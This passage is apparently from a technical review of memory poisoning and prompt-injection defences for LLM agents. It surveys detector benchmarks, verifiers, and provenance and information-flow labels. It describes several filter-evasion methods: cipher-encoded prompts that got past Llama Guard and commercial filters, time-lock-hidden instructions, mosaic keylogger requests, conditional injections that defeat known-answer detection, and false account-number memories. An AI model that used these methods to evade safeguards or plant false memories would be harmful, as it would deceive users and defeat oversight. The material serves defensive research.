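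Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, used a single detector to measure the gap between detecting instructions and detecting falsehoods. The detector is a small language model that reads the user's question together with the retrieved text. On test data of the same kind as its training data, it caught 99.4% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.6% of harmless texts. It caught almost none of the attacks in PoisonedRAG, a set of fluent passages that support false answers.

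The same detector did well on a similar-looking problem. Rai made 120 pairs of passages that share a sentence, which is harmless in one passage and malicious in the other. For example, "Delete all previous output" belongs in the manual for a disk utility but not in a news report. The detector labelled both passages correctly in 75% of pairs, compared with 17.5% for a keyword filter. In these pairs, the surrounding text shows whether the sentence belongs there, whereas the text around a false account number may contain no such evidence.

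### A screen tested on 360 false memories

Karunanidhi built Aegis, an open-source memory layer, and tested its working screen against plain falsehoods. The poor results are therefore unlikely to come from bias against a competitor's system.

The test used LongMemEval, a benchmark in which an assistant answers questions about a long chat history. Each question comes with about 50 sessions of conversation that contain the answer. For each of 120 questions, a language model received the question and its true answer, invented a plausible false answer, and wrote three short exchanges that asserted it. The playlist note comes from one of these exchanges, and the user actually had 20 playlists. The exchanges contained no instructions, and the model wrote them in one pass without testing them on the memory system. They added 360 false memories, which made up about 1.2% of the store.

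The agent answered 85.0% of the questions correctly before the attack and 30.0% after it. The system retrieved 15 memories for each question, and 20% of them were planted, so all three false exchanges reached the model every time. One of the three ranked first for every question, partly because it borrowed wording from the question. On the questions it no longer answered correctly, the agent sometimes declined to answer instead of repeating the false claim.

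Aegis screens each memory in four stages before storing it:

1. Checks on length, format and encoding.
2. A search for passwords, card numbers and other secrets.
3. Fixed rules that match typical injection phrases.
4. A language model that classifies the text, called only in certain cases, such as when the text comes from an untrusted channel.

With Claude Haiku 4.5 in the fourth stage, this screen flagged 83.2% of 250 indirect prompt injections. It refused none of the 360 false memories, although they arrived through an untrusted channel and so met a condition for the fourth stage. It did refuse 109 of the 124,462 exchanges loaded from the unpoisoned benchmark, because they contained strings that looked like passwords.

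The 83.2% also overstates injection detection. The search for secrets accounts for 62 percentage points, because many of the test injections contained text resembling login credentials. The language model added the other 21 points, and the injection rules added nothing on indirect injections.

Karunanidhi ran other detectors on the same injections and on NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences that contain words common in attacks. The table's last column gives their false positive rates on NotInject. All figures are percentages.

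| Detector | Direct injections flagged | Indirect injections flagged | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple keyword patterns | 14.4 | 0 | 1.5 |
| ProtectAI DeBERTa v2 | 41.4 | 66.0 | 42.8 |
| LLM Guard | 41.4 | 65.6 | 42.8 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 22.8 | 0 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 82.9 | 67.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 75.7 | 93.2 | 3.5 |
| Aegis, first three stages | 14.4 | 62.0 | 1.5 |
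| Aegis, all stages, with Haiku 4.5 | 74.1 | 83.2 | 3.5 |

ProtectAI's detector and LLM Guard would reject about two in five harmless notes of this kind, which would seriously hinder an agent that works on computer security. On ordinary text, both had a false positive rate of about 4%. Haiku alone caught more injections than the full Aegis system, which includes Haiku, at the same false positive rate. The paper's abstract reports the 83.2% with a false positive rate of 1.5%, but that lower rate is for the first three stages alone.

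The result of 0 out of 360 shows that a screen built to find instructions can miss false statements completely. It does not show that every other screen would do as badly, since Aegis did not try to judge whether a memory was true. Karunanidhi acknowledges that the conclusion about other screens depends on the argument that falsity is not visible in the text, not on this one measurement.

Karunanidhi describes the attack as the weakest available, which is fair if it refers to the wording. But the model that wrote the lies knew the exact question and the true answer, and the author of a web page will rarely know either. A typical attack might therefore reduce accuracy less than this one did, while an attacker who refined the wording against the retrieval system might reduce it more. Because screening had failed, Karunanidhi then tested a defence that ranks memories by the trustworthiness of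 their source, with mixed results.

### False alarms in a large store

Suppose a much better detector existed, with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 5%. The bound allows this only if TV is at least 0.85. Now apply the detector to a store with the same proportion of false memories as Karunanidhi's, where 360 of 30,000 writes are false and 29,640 are good:

- False memories caught: 0.90 × 360 = 324
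- False memories missed: 360 − 324 = 36
- Good memories flagged: 0.05 × 29,640 = 1,482

The detector flags 1,806 memories, and only 18% of them are false. If the agent discards everything flagged, it loses more than four good memories for each false one it removes. If it asks the user to review them instead, at 20 seconds each, the review would take ten hours, and most people would stop reading the warnings long before the end.

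The share of alarms that are correct falls as attacks become rarer. If only 36 of the 30,000 writes were false, the detector would flag about 1,500 good memories and 32 false ones, so about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

An attacker can also submit several versions of the same claim. If a detector has an independent 10% chance of missing each version, the chance that at least one of three gets through is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Recall of 90% per text therefore becomes about 73% per claim. In practice the misses would probably not be independent, since a detector that passes one version is likely to pass a close paraphrase.

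Making the detector stricter catches more false memories but also flags more good ones. If TV were 0.2, as in the example with three styles of note, a false positive rate of 5% would limit recall to 25%. The detector would catch at most 90 of the 360 false memories and still flag 1,482 good ones.

### Instructions that a faster filter cannot find

Unlike a false claim, an instruction payload contains evidence of the attack in its text, so a good enough filter might be able to find it. Two theoretical papers show limits to what filters can guarantee even for these payloads. Both papers are about harmful prompts and outputs rather than falsity, so they apply to the payload that tells an agent to save a claim, not to the claim itself.

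*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers a filter that reads each prompt before a powerful model does. The filter runs much faster than the model, as commercial filters usually must to keep costs and delays down. The proof exploits this difference with a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a known amount of computing time to solve.

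To solve the puzzle, a solver starts with a number r and squares it t times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. The number n is the product of two secret primes. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't speed this up. The person who set the puzzle knows the primes and can use them to take a shortcut.

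A toy version has n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. A solver starts from 2 and squares ten times modulo 77, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The setter computes (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 60 to get a remainder of 4, and reaches the same answer from 2⁴ = 16. The shortcut still takes almost no time with primes hundreds of digits long and millions of squarings.

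To hide an instruction, the attacker encrypts it with a key derived from the solution to a puzzle. The puzzle and the encrypted instruction together look like random numbers. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose each next word. The attacker supplies these numbers instead, and the model produces an ordinary-looking prompt whose exact wording encodes them. The target model recovers the numbers from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and carries it out. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

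The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers widely believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the filter is significantly faster than the model and that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide the numbers in. The model in the theorem is specially built to look for hidden puzzles and solve them. Ball and colleagues prove that such a model exists for any source of varied, innocent prompts, which is weaker than proving that every model can be attacked in this way.

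They prove a related result for filters that check a model's output, which holds even when the filter has more computing time than the model. But it applies only when the harm in an output is itself hard to compute, as with a business plan whose bad effects appear only years later.

Ball and colleagues concede that their model, which decodes puzzles hidden in the wording of a prompt, is contrived. They argue that a filter from an outside company is supposed to work whatever model it protects, so one counterexample is enough to disprove a general guarantee. They also cite a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that had seemed artificial until attackers used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million. A revised version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), adds experiments with simple codes. Encoding harmful prompts with a Caesar cipher, which shifts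 each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, raised the share that got past the filter Llama Guard from 34% to 88%.

Similar tricks have worked on commercial products. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues got forbidden requests past the filters of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok by writing them in a substitution cipher that the models could decode but the filters could not.

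These replies answer only part of the objection. The counterexample disproves a guarantee that covers all models, but it doesn't show how often a filter will fail on the model a company actually uses. The cipher experiments show a real gap in ability between filter and model, but a better filter could decode a Caesar cipher, whereas the theorem concerns puzzles that no fast filter can solve. Quanta's headline is therefore broader than the proof. The theorem about prompts also wouldn't apply if a company used a filter as powerful as the model, though that would be expensive.

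A filter that receives only the sentence in the playlist note lacks the information needed to tell whether it is true, and more computing power would not supply that information. Extra computing power would help a filter that has too little time to solve a puzzle.

### Harmful wholes made of permitted parts

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) derive their limits on filtering in other ways, beginning with Rice's theorem from the theory of computation. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does, such as whether it ever accepts a certain input. Unless all programs have such a property or none do, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Models can read and write programs, so a filter that tried to judge every program by its behaviour would face an undecidable problem.

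Rice's theorem assumes a machine with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real computers. Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that no method works in every case. Antivirus software faces the same theoretical limit and still catches a great deal of malware. The theorem is a good reason to distrust a promise of complete detection, but it is little help in predicting how well a filter will perform on typical attacks.

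Another of their arguments is closer to the playlist example, because the deciding fact is outside the text. Suppose a user asks a model to encrypt its answer. The resulting string might decrypt to harmless or forbidden text, depending on which key the reader has. A filter that doesn't know the key has to treat the string the same way in both cases.

Glukhov and colleagues also describe mosaic prompts, in which an attacker asks for harmless parts and assembles them into something harmful. For example, an attacker who wants a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types, can ask in three separate conversations for an email inviting someone to download a file, a function that saves keystrokes to a file, and a function that sends a file by email. Each request has legitimate uses, and a filter that checks them separately has no access to the plan that connects them. The attacker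 must already know how to combine the parts, which limits the attack in practice. But Glukhov and colleagues note that a tool receiving a model's outputs might combine them itself. An agent that retrieves several memories at once routinely does something similar.

### Memories that become harmful after storage

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,227 attack cases on ten language models. In some cases, a single record contains the whole attack, such as a claim that a company's production system has moved to an address the attacker controls. In others, the attacker splits the content across several records. For example, one mentions that there are two systems, another that the new one is faster, and a third gives its address. This attack works only if the agent retrieves the records together and draws the intended conclusion. The remaining cases use a record, such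 as a rule to send a copy of the end-of-month financial report to an outside address, that has no effect until a certain situation arises.

In the example with several records, the record that gives the address is suspicious to anyone who knows the real address. A more careful attacker could use only true statements. Suppose the supplier has changed banks, and the attacker has opened an account ending in 4471 at the new bank. One memory records the supplier's move, and another records that an account with that number exists there. A fact-checker could confirm both, but an agent that retrieved them together to pay an invoice might conclude that the account belonged to the supplier.

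A later event can also make a stored memory harmful. A note might correctly give the web address of a supplier's payment page. If the supplier later lets the address lapse and an attacker registers it, an agent that follows the note will reach the attacker's site, even though the note was true and harmless when the agent stored it.

The table gives the percentage of tests in which the agent's later answer matched the attacker's goal. The consistency check compares a new memory with trusted ones already in the store. The language-model judge receives the new memory, its source and a summary of the store. PromptGuard is an injection detector that the researchers adapted to screen memories. The combined defence uses the consistency check, also checks for unusual content, and favours reliable sources when retrieving memories.

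| Defence | One record | Several records | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 |
| Consistency check | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 |
| Language-model judge | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 |
| PromptGuard | 12.6 | 30.4 | 35.1 |
| Combined defence | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 |

Two differences between the tests explain much of why these figures are better than Karunanidhi's 0 out of 360. The consistency check and the judge both had information from the existing store, so they could check a new address against the old one instead of relying on the text alone. Many of the planted records also contained clues, such as an unfamiliar address or words announcing a change, whereas the false playlist count had neither.

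A plain perplexity filter again performed badly. It reduced the overall share of successful attacks only from 62.6% to 58.6%, while the agent's accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 94.4% to 61.3%. Genuine work notes are full of hostnames, settings and bits of code, which are less predictable to a language model than a well-written false claim.

Gao and colleagues conclude that checks made when a record is written to memory have a structural blind spot for attacks that depend on several records or a later trigger. Their results support this better for attacks that use several records. The consistency check cut successful attacks by 89% when they used a single record, but by only 56% when they used several. The judge, however, cut attacks with a later trigger by 75%, slightly more than the 73% it achieved on single records. A rule about copying reports to an outside address may do nothing until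 the end of the month, but its text can look suspicious from the start, so a trigger is much more useful to an attacker when the stored text also looks normal.

Spreading an attack over several records has a disadvantage for the attacker, because the agent has to retrieve all of them. With write-time defences in place, 39% of these attacks got their records into the store, but the agent did not retrieve them all. When the agent did retrieve the full set, the records changed its answer as intended in 84% of cases.

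The defences were also allowed to refuse many good memories. Gao and colleagues set adjustable thresholds so that a filter would keep about 85% of clean memories and refuse about 15%. In the store of 30,000 writes, that would be more than 4,400 good memories refused. Accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed near 94% under the defences in the table, but those tasks relied on information the agent had from the beginning and did not require it to accept a genuine update. In a separate test that required genuine updates, a control that refused every new memory limited successful attacks to 3.7%, but the agent completed only 2.2% of the tasks correctly.

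## Language models as fact-checkers of memory

The language-model judge in Gao and colleagues' tests is a verifier, a language model that judges whether a memory is true or malicious. A verifier's ability to catch bad memories depends on the information it can consult. Some verifiers have only the text of the memory. Others also use what the model learned in training, compare the memory with others in the store, or look up the claim in outside sources.

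### The text alone

Suppose a language model must verify the note "Supplier's bank account changed; new number ends in 4471" from its text alone. The model can assess the note's tone and subject and check it for instructions, but a true note and a false one would have the same wording. The error bound for text-only detectors therefore applies to language models as much as to simpler filters.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) measured the trade-off between stopping attacks and allowing legitimate actions. A language-model judge scored each memory from 0 to 100 for maliciousness, and the agent blocked any memory whose score reached a set threshold. The test included 81 attack episodes and 27 legitimate ones across three models. The attacks used laundering, in which a step such as the agent paraphrasing a web page makes content from an untrusted source appear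 to come from a trusted one.

| Blocking threshold | Attacks that succeeded (of 81) | Legitimate actions allowed (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 20 | 15 | 23 |
| 50 | 18 | 24 |
| 75 | 21 | 27 |
| 100 | 45 | 27 |

No threshold stopped every attack and still allowed any legitimate action. At the strictest setting that allowed all 27 legitimate actions, 25.9% of the attacks succeeded. Because the samples were small, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 36%, and the judge might still block one in ten legitimate actions over a longer run. Louck was also testing the judge as a rival to his own defence. But the pattern is what one would expect when good and bad memories read alike. *MemLineage* (2026) explains why this happens with laundered text. When an agent summarises a poisoned page, the result is a genuine summary, which cannot be distinguished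 from a harmless one without provenance information.

How well this defence works depends heavily on which model acts as the judge. In a larger study, Louck ran 4,032 attacks on agents built on eight models, with each model acting as its own judge. The judges cut the attacks' overall success rate from 31.2% to 10.6%, while performance on legitimate tasks fell from 95.9% to 93.0%. GPT-5-chat flagged nothing, so it gave its agent no protection. Claude Opus 4.1 stopped every attack without blocking any additional legitimate work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stopped every attack, but its performance on legitimate tasks fell from 96% to 81%.

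The Opus result shows that a text-only judge can be very good when the text contains signs of an attack. Many of these attacks contained stored instructions or made-up assurances that someone had approved the action. A bare account number gives the judge much less evidence.

### Known-answer detection

Known-answer detection checks text by exploiting a model's tendency to follow injected instructions. Before the agent reads an outside text, the system passes it to a separate detection model. The system puts an instruction before the text, telling the model to repeat a secret key, such as a random string of letters, and ignore whatever follows. If the model returns the key, the system treats the text as clean. If the key is missing, an instruction in the text has probably diverted the model. DataSentinel, which missed 91.6% of the MemGhost emails, works this way. Its developers trained the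 detection model to be unusually easy to divert, so that even a weak injection would stop it from returning the key.

Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, analysed how such a detector can miss an attack, which happens when the detection model returns the key although the text contains an injection. The model may have ignored the injection and done as the defender asked, or it may have followed an injection that led it to return the key.

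Training the model to be easily diverted makes it less likely to miss an injection by ignoring it, but more likely to obey one designed to produce the key. The attacker doesn't need to know the key, because it is in the same context window as the attacker's text. A conditional injection can pass the test when the test is present and attack the agent when it is not. Choudhary and colleagues used such an attack to reduce the detection rate to as low as 1.5%, and the injected task succeeded in up to 88% of cases. They did this without access to the model's internals or an automated search for effective wording.

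A developer might fix that weakness by hiding the test from the text's author. The supplier note would still pass, because it contains no instruction that could stop the detection model from repeating the key. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about DataSentinel in the context of criminal investigation, where a model may read the contents of a suspect's seized computer and the suspect has a strong motive to leave false statements there.

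### The model's own knowledge

A verifier can also compare a claim with what the model learned in training. If the planted note said that a German supplier now wanted payment in Deutschmarks, almost any model would flag the claim, because Germany gave up that currency more than twenty years ago. But the model has no such knowledge of a small company's bank account. If the training data included the old account number, the model might reject a genuine change.

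Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, tested how well this kind of knowledge holds up when a false claim comes with supporting evidence. They used 4,800 false claims in eight subject areas, including health, technology and sport. GPT-4.1 made each claim by distorting a real news article at one of three levels of subtlety. It then wrote the evidence over several rounds, with one copy of the model drafting, another looking for conflicts with well-known facts, and a third rewriting the draft to remove them. Six models, one of them run both with and without step-by-step reasoning, rated their belief in each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). The table gives average ratings for the subtlest claims.

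| Model | No evidence | First-draft evidence | Evidence after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 |
| Llama3-8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, no reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.36 |

Without evidence, every model leaned towards disbelief, and GPT-5 rated the crudest falsehoods only 1.19 on average. First-draft evidence made little difference and sometimes made a model more sceptical. Refined evidence moved every model to the believing side of the scale. The paper's headline figure, a 93.0% average increase, is a relative rise in these scores, not the share of claims the models came to believe.

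Reasoning made Qwen-turbo's results worse. Wan and colleagues suggest that a model trained to reason builds on the premises it receives and gives more weight to their consistency than to their truth. The false evidence affected advice as well as ratings, changing 29% of GPT-5's recommendations on 800 practical questions, such as whether to get vaccinated.

An attacker who controls a web page can supply false evidence to support a false claim. A page that gives a new account number could also include an invented letter from the bank, notice to customers and quotation from the finance director. A verifier that reads this material along with the claim may be more confident in the claim than one that reads the claim alone.

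Wan and colleagues had some success with warnings from an additional model, which read the evidence first and described what it seemed designed to make the reader believe. GPT-5's average rating of the subtlest false claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81 with warnings from GPT-4.1, but only to 3.51 with warnings from Qwen2.5-72B. GPT-4.1 had written the false evidence, which may have helped it recognise the method. The same warnings could also reduce belief in true claims, because genuine evidence, such as a bank's letter about a changed account, is also designed to be believed. The ratings cover only false claims, so they do not measure this effect.

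### Claims that fill a gap

A verifier can fail even when the lack of support is easy to notice. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added an unsupported premise to the question in each of a set of arithmetic word problems. Usable premises supplied a number the model could calculate with, while inert ones did not. In one problem that gave no prices, the question required a total in dollars. When the added premise was that Jones was born in Ohio, one model replied that there was no financial information. When the premise was instead that Jones sold each item for $3, the same model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42.

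The experiment used four models from two families, the largest with 26 billion parameters, and 150 problems for each combination of conditions. When the invented premise was usable, models pointed out that the question was unanswerable 8 to 30 percentage points less often and answered it 9 to 37 points more often. Madiraju cautions that the premises had no support but were not shown to be false, that nobody had told the models to reject them, and that a person who hears "given that Jones sells them for $3" would also do the sum.

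An agent paying an invoice is in a similar position. It needs an account number, and the planted memory supplies one. If the memory store had no account number, the agent would probably stop and ask.

Madiraju also tested the models as judges. Each model read worked solutions and decided whether the answer followed. Some solutions contained an invented fact and others lacked a necessary step. The largest model flagged 29.3% of the solutions with an invented fact and only 2.0% of the intact ones, so it had some ability to spot an insertion. The three smaller models flagged between 0.7% and 21.3% of the solutions with an invented fact. All four models passed between 78% and 99% of the solutions with a missing step, though a judge could reasonably do so where the step was easy to infer.

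Telling the model to be careful did not help in the one case Madiraju tried. When a small model had to label each question as one to answer, query or reject before responding, its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. Larger models may respond better to such an instruction, but a developer who adds a "check this first" line to a prompt should still measure whether it improves the checking.

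### Other memories

A verifier can check a new note against what the memory store already holds. If the store has an account number for the supplier, say one ending in 0926, the verifier can see that the new note contradicts it. This check is useful, and language models do it well, but it does not show which number is right. A genuine change of bank contradicts the old record in the same way, so a verifier that always keeps the older record will block every real update. If this is the first invoice from a new supplier, there is no older number to compare.

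Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, developed a more elaborate check that looks for disagreement in what memories lead the agent to do. It works in five steps:

1. The agent retrieves several memories related to the request, four in most of the experiments.
2. For each memory separately, the model writes out how it would reason from that memory to a response.
3. The system reduces each piece of reasoning to a chain of entities and relations, and scores how far the chain departs from the others.
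4. It drops any memory whose score exceeds a threshold, and files the deviant chain in a separate store of "lessons".
5. Before acting, it compares the agent's plan with those lessons and has the agent revise a plan that resembles one.

For example, an agent's memory might contain advice to always prioritise emails that look urgent, which seems sensible in isolation. When a phishing email arrives, that advice leads to opening it, while the agent's other experiences with suspicious messages lead to caution. The check can therefore expose a memory that does harm only in certain situations, which inspecting records one at a time would probably miss.

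Wei and colleagues tested this on an agent that answers questions about health records. Without a defence, every attack succeeded end to end. With the consensus check, between 6% and 36% did, depending on the model and the retrieval system. A language model that audited the records left the rate at 100% in three of four set-ups and at 72% in the other. The paper's headline reduction of over 95% is in how often poisoned memories survive retrieval, an earlier stage of the attack. On a general question-answering task the gains were smaller, and in one set-up attack success fell only from 48% to 43%. The check also reduced accuracy on the health-record task when there was no attack, by up to 12 points, in three of the four set-ups.

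Retrieving more memories lowered the attack success rate, in one set-up from 42% with two memories to 4% with eight. This makes sense if most of the store is sound, as Wei and colleagues assume, because a larger sample is then more likely to have a sound majority. An attacker who can plant many memories can make most of the sample false. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), the check works against attacks that plant few records but fails against one that floods the store with forged entries that agree with each other.

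Torres and colleagues raise an objection more relevant to the supplier example, arguing that the method cannot be applied to memories of facts because these have no comparable reasoning paths. Memories of handling past emails all bear on how to handle the next one, but a request to pay the supplier might retrieve a note on delivery terms, a contact's name and the planted account number. Only the planted note concerns the account, so there is no majority for it to contradict. If the system dropped it for being the odd one out, it would drop a true account number just as readily. The version of the defence that *MemForm* (2026) adapted for a benchmark skips the check when there is only one record, because consensus is then undefined.

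### Outside sources

Verifiers work best when they can examine the thing a claim is about. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, tested models that review code for security flaws. He wrote 100 samples in three programming languages, each with one known flaw, and added comments meant to mislead the reviewer. One type of comment stated that the security team had already audited and approved the code. Across eight models and 9,366 evaluations, the misleading comments changed the detection rate by −5 to +4 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

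This is good evidence that a confident false statement doesn't always fool a language model. Thornton argues that the reviewer can find the flaw in the code itself, whatever the comment claims. He contrasts this with reviewing scientific papers, where quality is partly a matter of opinion and planted instructions have easily swayed models. The study is limited because the comments were fixed in advance, so no attacker adapted them to a particular model, and because the three most elaborate kinds appeared on only 30 samples.

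Results improved further when Thornton gave the reviewer findings from an independent source, a conventional code-scanning program. The reviewer then detected 96.9% of flaws, including 47% of those it had previously missed. The samples favoured this approach, since he had confirmed beforehand that such programs could detect every flaw.

Similar evidence exists for memories of completed tasks. *MemGuard* (2026), a different system from A-MemGuard, has a verifier judge how well each task went and stores the verdict with the memory. The agent uses these verdicts when it retrieves, merges or retires memories. MemGuard outperformed the strongest earlier memory method in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by 5.3 to 7.9 points on one set of web tasks. The tests measured usefulness and involved no attacker, but they show that a verifier's judgement can be worth keeping when the record of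 a task contains evidence of the outcome.

The supplier's bank account is the equivalent of the code, but the verifier can't examine it. A web search is unlikely to confirm the account number, because many companies give their bank details only on invoices and contracts. Banks won't tell a stranger who owns an account, although some compare the payee's name with the name on the account before making a transfer. The remaining sources are the user's accounting records, which hold the old account number, and the supplier, whom the user can call on a phone number from an earlier contract.

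Much of what an agent remembers cannot be checked against public sources. To confirm a colleague's new email address, a verifier would need access to the colleague or the company directory. Recent facts are also hard to check, even when they are public. If a supplier announced a new address this morning, a search engine may still return the old one, so a true change looks as unsupported as a false one. A verifier without access to the right record should answer "unknown". The system still has to decide what to do with the memory, and neither storing every unknown claim nor refusing them all is satisfactory.

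Checking public claims is possible but expensive. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven models write misleading articles on 60 topics, using seven methods to get them to comply. Each model was tried twice on every topic with each method, once to invent an article and once to distort a real one, for 5,880 attempts. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent with web search then checked the claims in the usable articles. On average, an article cost 1.45 cents to write and 17.86 cents to check, about 12 times as much. For individual models, the ratio ranged from 3.6 to 169. Web searches made up about two-thirds of the checking cost.

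At that price, checking all 30,000 writes in the store from the earlier example would cost more than $5,000. A one-sentence memory should be cheaper to check than an article with many claims, and an agent could limit its searches to claims that might lead to a payment or another serious action. But an attacker can choose claims that are hard to check. Huang and colleagues found articles that cited real government agencies for statements that the agent could not verify without an expert or unpublished data. The distorted articles posed another difficulty because most of their content was still true. With one method, the agent found support for 82.7% of the claims, only 13.6 percentage points below the figure for the original articles.

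Attackers can also target the sources a verifier consults. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on attackers who insert false documents into the collections that fact-checking systems search, or who get their own documents ranked as the best evidence. A verifier that browses the web also reads untrusted text, which can contain a prompt injection aimed at the verifier.

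### Why a second verifier may add little

A natural response to an unreliable verifier is to add another. How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses a share p of false claims, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur together. The chance that both miss a claim is

P(both miss) = p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)

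If two verifiers each miss 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both miss the same claim 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%, and with a correlation of 1 the second verifier adds nothing.

Adding a second verifier also adds false alarms. In the earlier store of 30,000 writes, one detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate caught 324 false memories and flagged 1,482 good ones. Two verifiers with the same rates and a miss correlation of 0.5 catch about 340 false memories. If their false alarms are independent and the system discards whatever either of them flags, it also loses about 2,890 good memories. The second verifier therefore catches about 16 more false memories and causes the system to discard about 1,400 more good ones.

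The evidence is mixed on how often different verifiers make the same mistakes. On Louck's attacks, a judge using one model flagged nothing while a judge using another stopped everything, so a pair of different models could have done far better than the weaker one alone. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, evidence refined by GPT-4.1 raised belief across all seven models. Using models from different companies probably helps most with attacks that one model recognises from their wording, and least with claims that none of the models has the information to judge.

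Verifiers' errors are more strongly correlated when they share a source. Suppose three verifiers all search the web, and for 8% of false claims the attacker's page appears in the results and convinces every model that reads it. All three will then accept those claims, and adding more verifiers that search the web would not reduce the share of false claims accepted below 8%. It would be better to have one verifier search the web, another check the accounting system, and the user telephone the supplier, because the attacker would have to deceive all three separately.

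Memories that seem to confirm one another may all originate with one author. Three notes that give the account number as 4471 might come from three web pages by the same person, or from one page that the agent summarised three times. They corroborate the number only if they come from trusted sources that are independent of the one that made the claim. A verifier cannot tell this from the wording of the notes, so the agent needs to record where each one came from.

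## Tracking where each memory came from

A memory system can record where a memory came from without judging whether it is true. When the agent in the supplier example saves "Supplier's bank account changed; new number ends in 4471", the software around the model has just fetched a web page, so it can attach a provenance label naming the web as the channel. If the user had typed the same sentence, the label would name the user. The two notes have the same wording but different labels, so the bound on text-only detectors does not apply.

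Labelling memories by source works only if the attacker cannot influence the label. Louck therefore requires a trusted part of the software to set the label from the channel through which the memory arrived, never from its content. A web page that claims to come from the supplier's finance director is still labelled as a web page. The channel must also be authenticated, for example by having a tool sign its responses. An attacker who takes over a trusted tool can still produce memories with trusted labels.

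Text that arrives through the user's own channel may have been written by someone else, as with the "Summarize with AI" buttons or an invoice that the user uploads. A simple scheme would label this text as the user's. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) proposes a separate label for text from uploaded files, so that it cannot lead to an irreversible action without explicit authorisation.

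A memory with a trusted label can also be out of date. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, point out that an organisation's own revoked policy passes every provenance check, because the organisation wrote it. If the supplier really changed banks, the user's record of the old account, ending in 0926, would keep its trusted label.

### How labels combine

Information-flow control tracks what happens when data with different levels of trust mix. Two ideas from the 1970s underlie most of it. Kenneth Biba's integrity rule keeps less trusted data from influencing more trusted data. In one version, a program's trust level drops to that of the least trusted data it has read. Dorothy Denning's lattice model orders labels and defines which label applies when data with any two labels are combined.

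The simplest lattice has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) write the result of combining them as T ⊔ U = U, so anything made from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. They also describe a richer lattice in which each label is the set of people who could have written the data, and combining two pieces of data merges their sets.

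If trusted data have level 1 and untrusted data level 0, the propagation rule for a derived memory m is

level(m) = min { level(x) : x is an input to m }

Everything in the context window when the model wrote m counts as an input, because the software cannot determine which parts the model used. The table applies this rule to the supplier example.

| Item | Inputs and their levels | Level |
|---|---|---|
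| Web page | Fetched from an outside site | 0 |
| Agent's note about the new account | User's question (1), web page (0) | 0 |
| Weekly summary of supplier details | Agent's note (0), payment terms the user typed (1) | 0 |
| Proposed payment to 4471 | User's request to pay (1), weekly summary (0) | 0 |

A payment tool that accepts only level 1 account numbers would refuse this payment without establishing that the number is false. If the supplier really had changed banks and announced it on the same page, every level in the table would be the same.

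### Labels within one session

Costa and colleagues built FIDES, a planner that uses such labels. A planner is the part of an agent that decides when to query the model and when to run a tool. FIDES attaches two labels to every message, tool result and argument, one for integrity (who could have influenced the data) and one for confidentiality (who may read it). Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. A typical policy allows a consequential action only if the decision to call the tool and all the arguments are trusted.

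A basic planner with this policy soon gets stuck. Suppose the user asks the agent to read the latest three emails and send them to a colleague on Slack. The emails are untrusted, so once they enter the context window, every later decision is untrusted and the agent cannot send the message.

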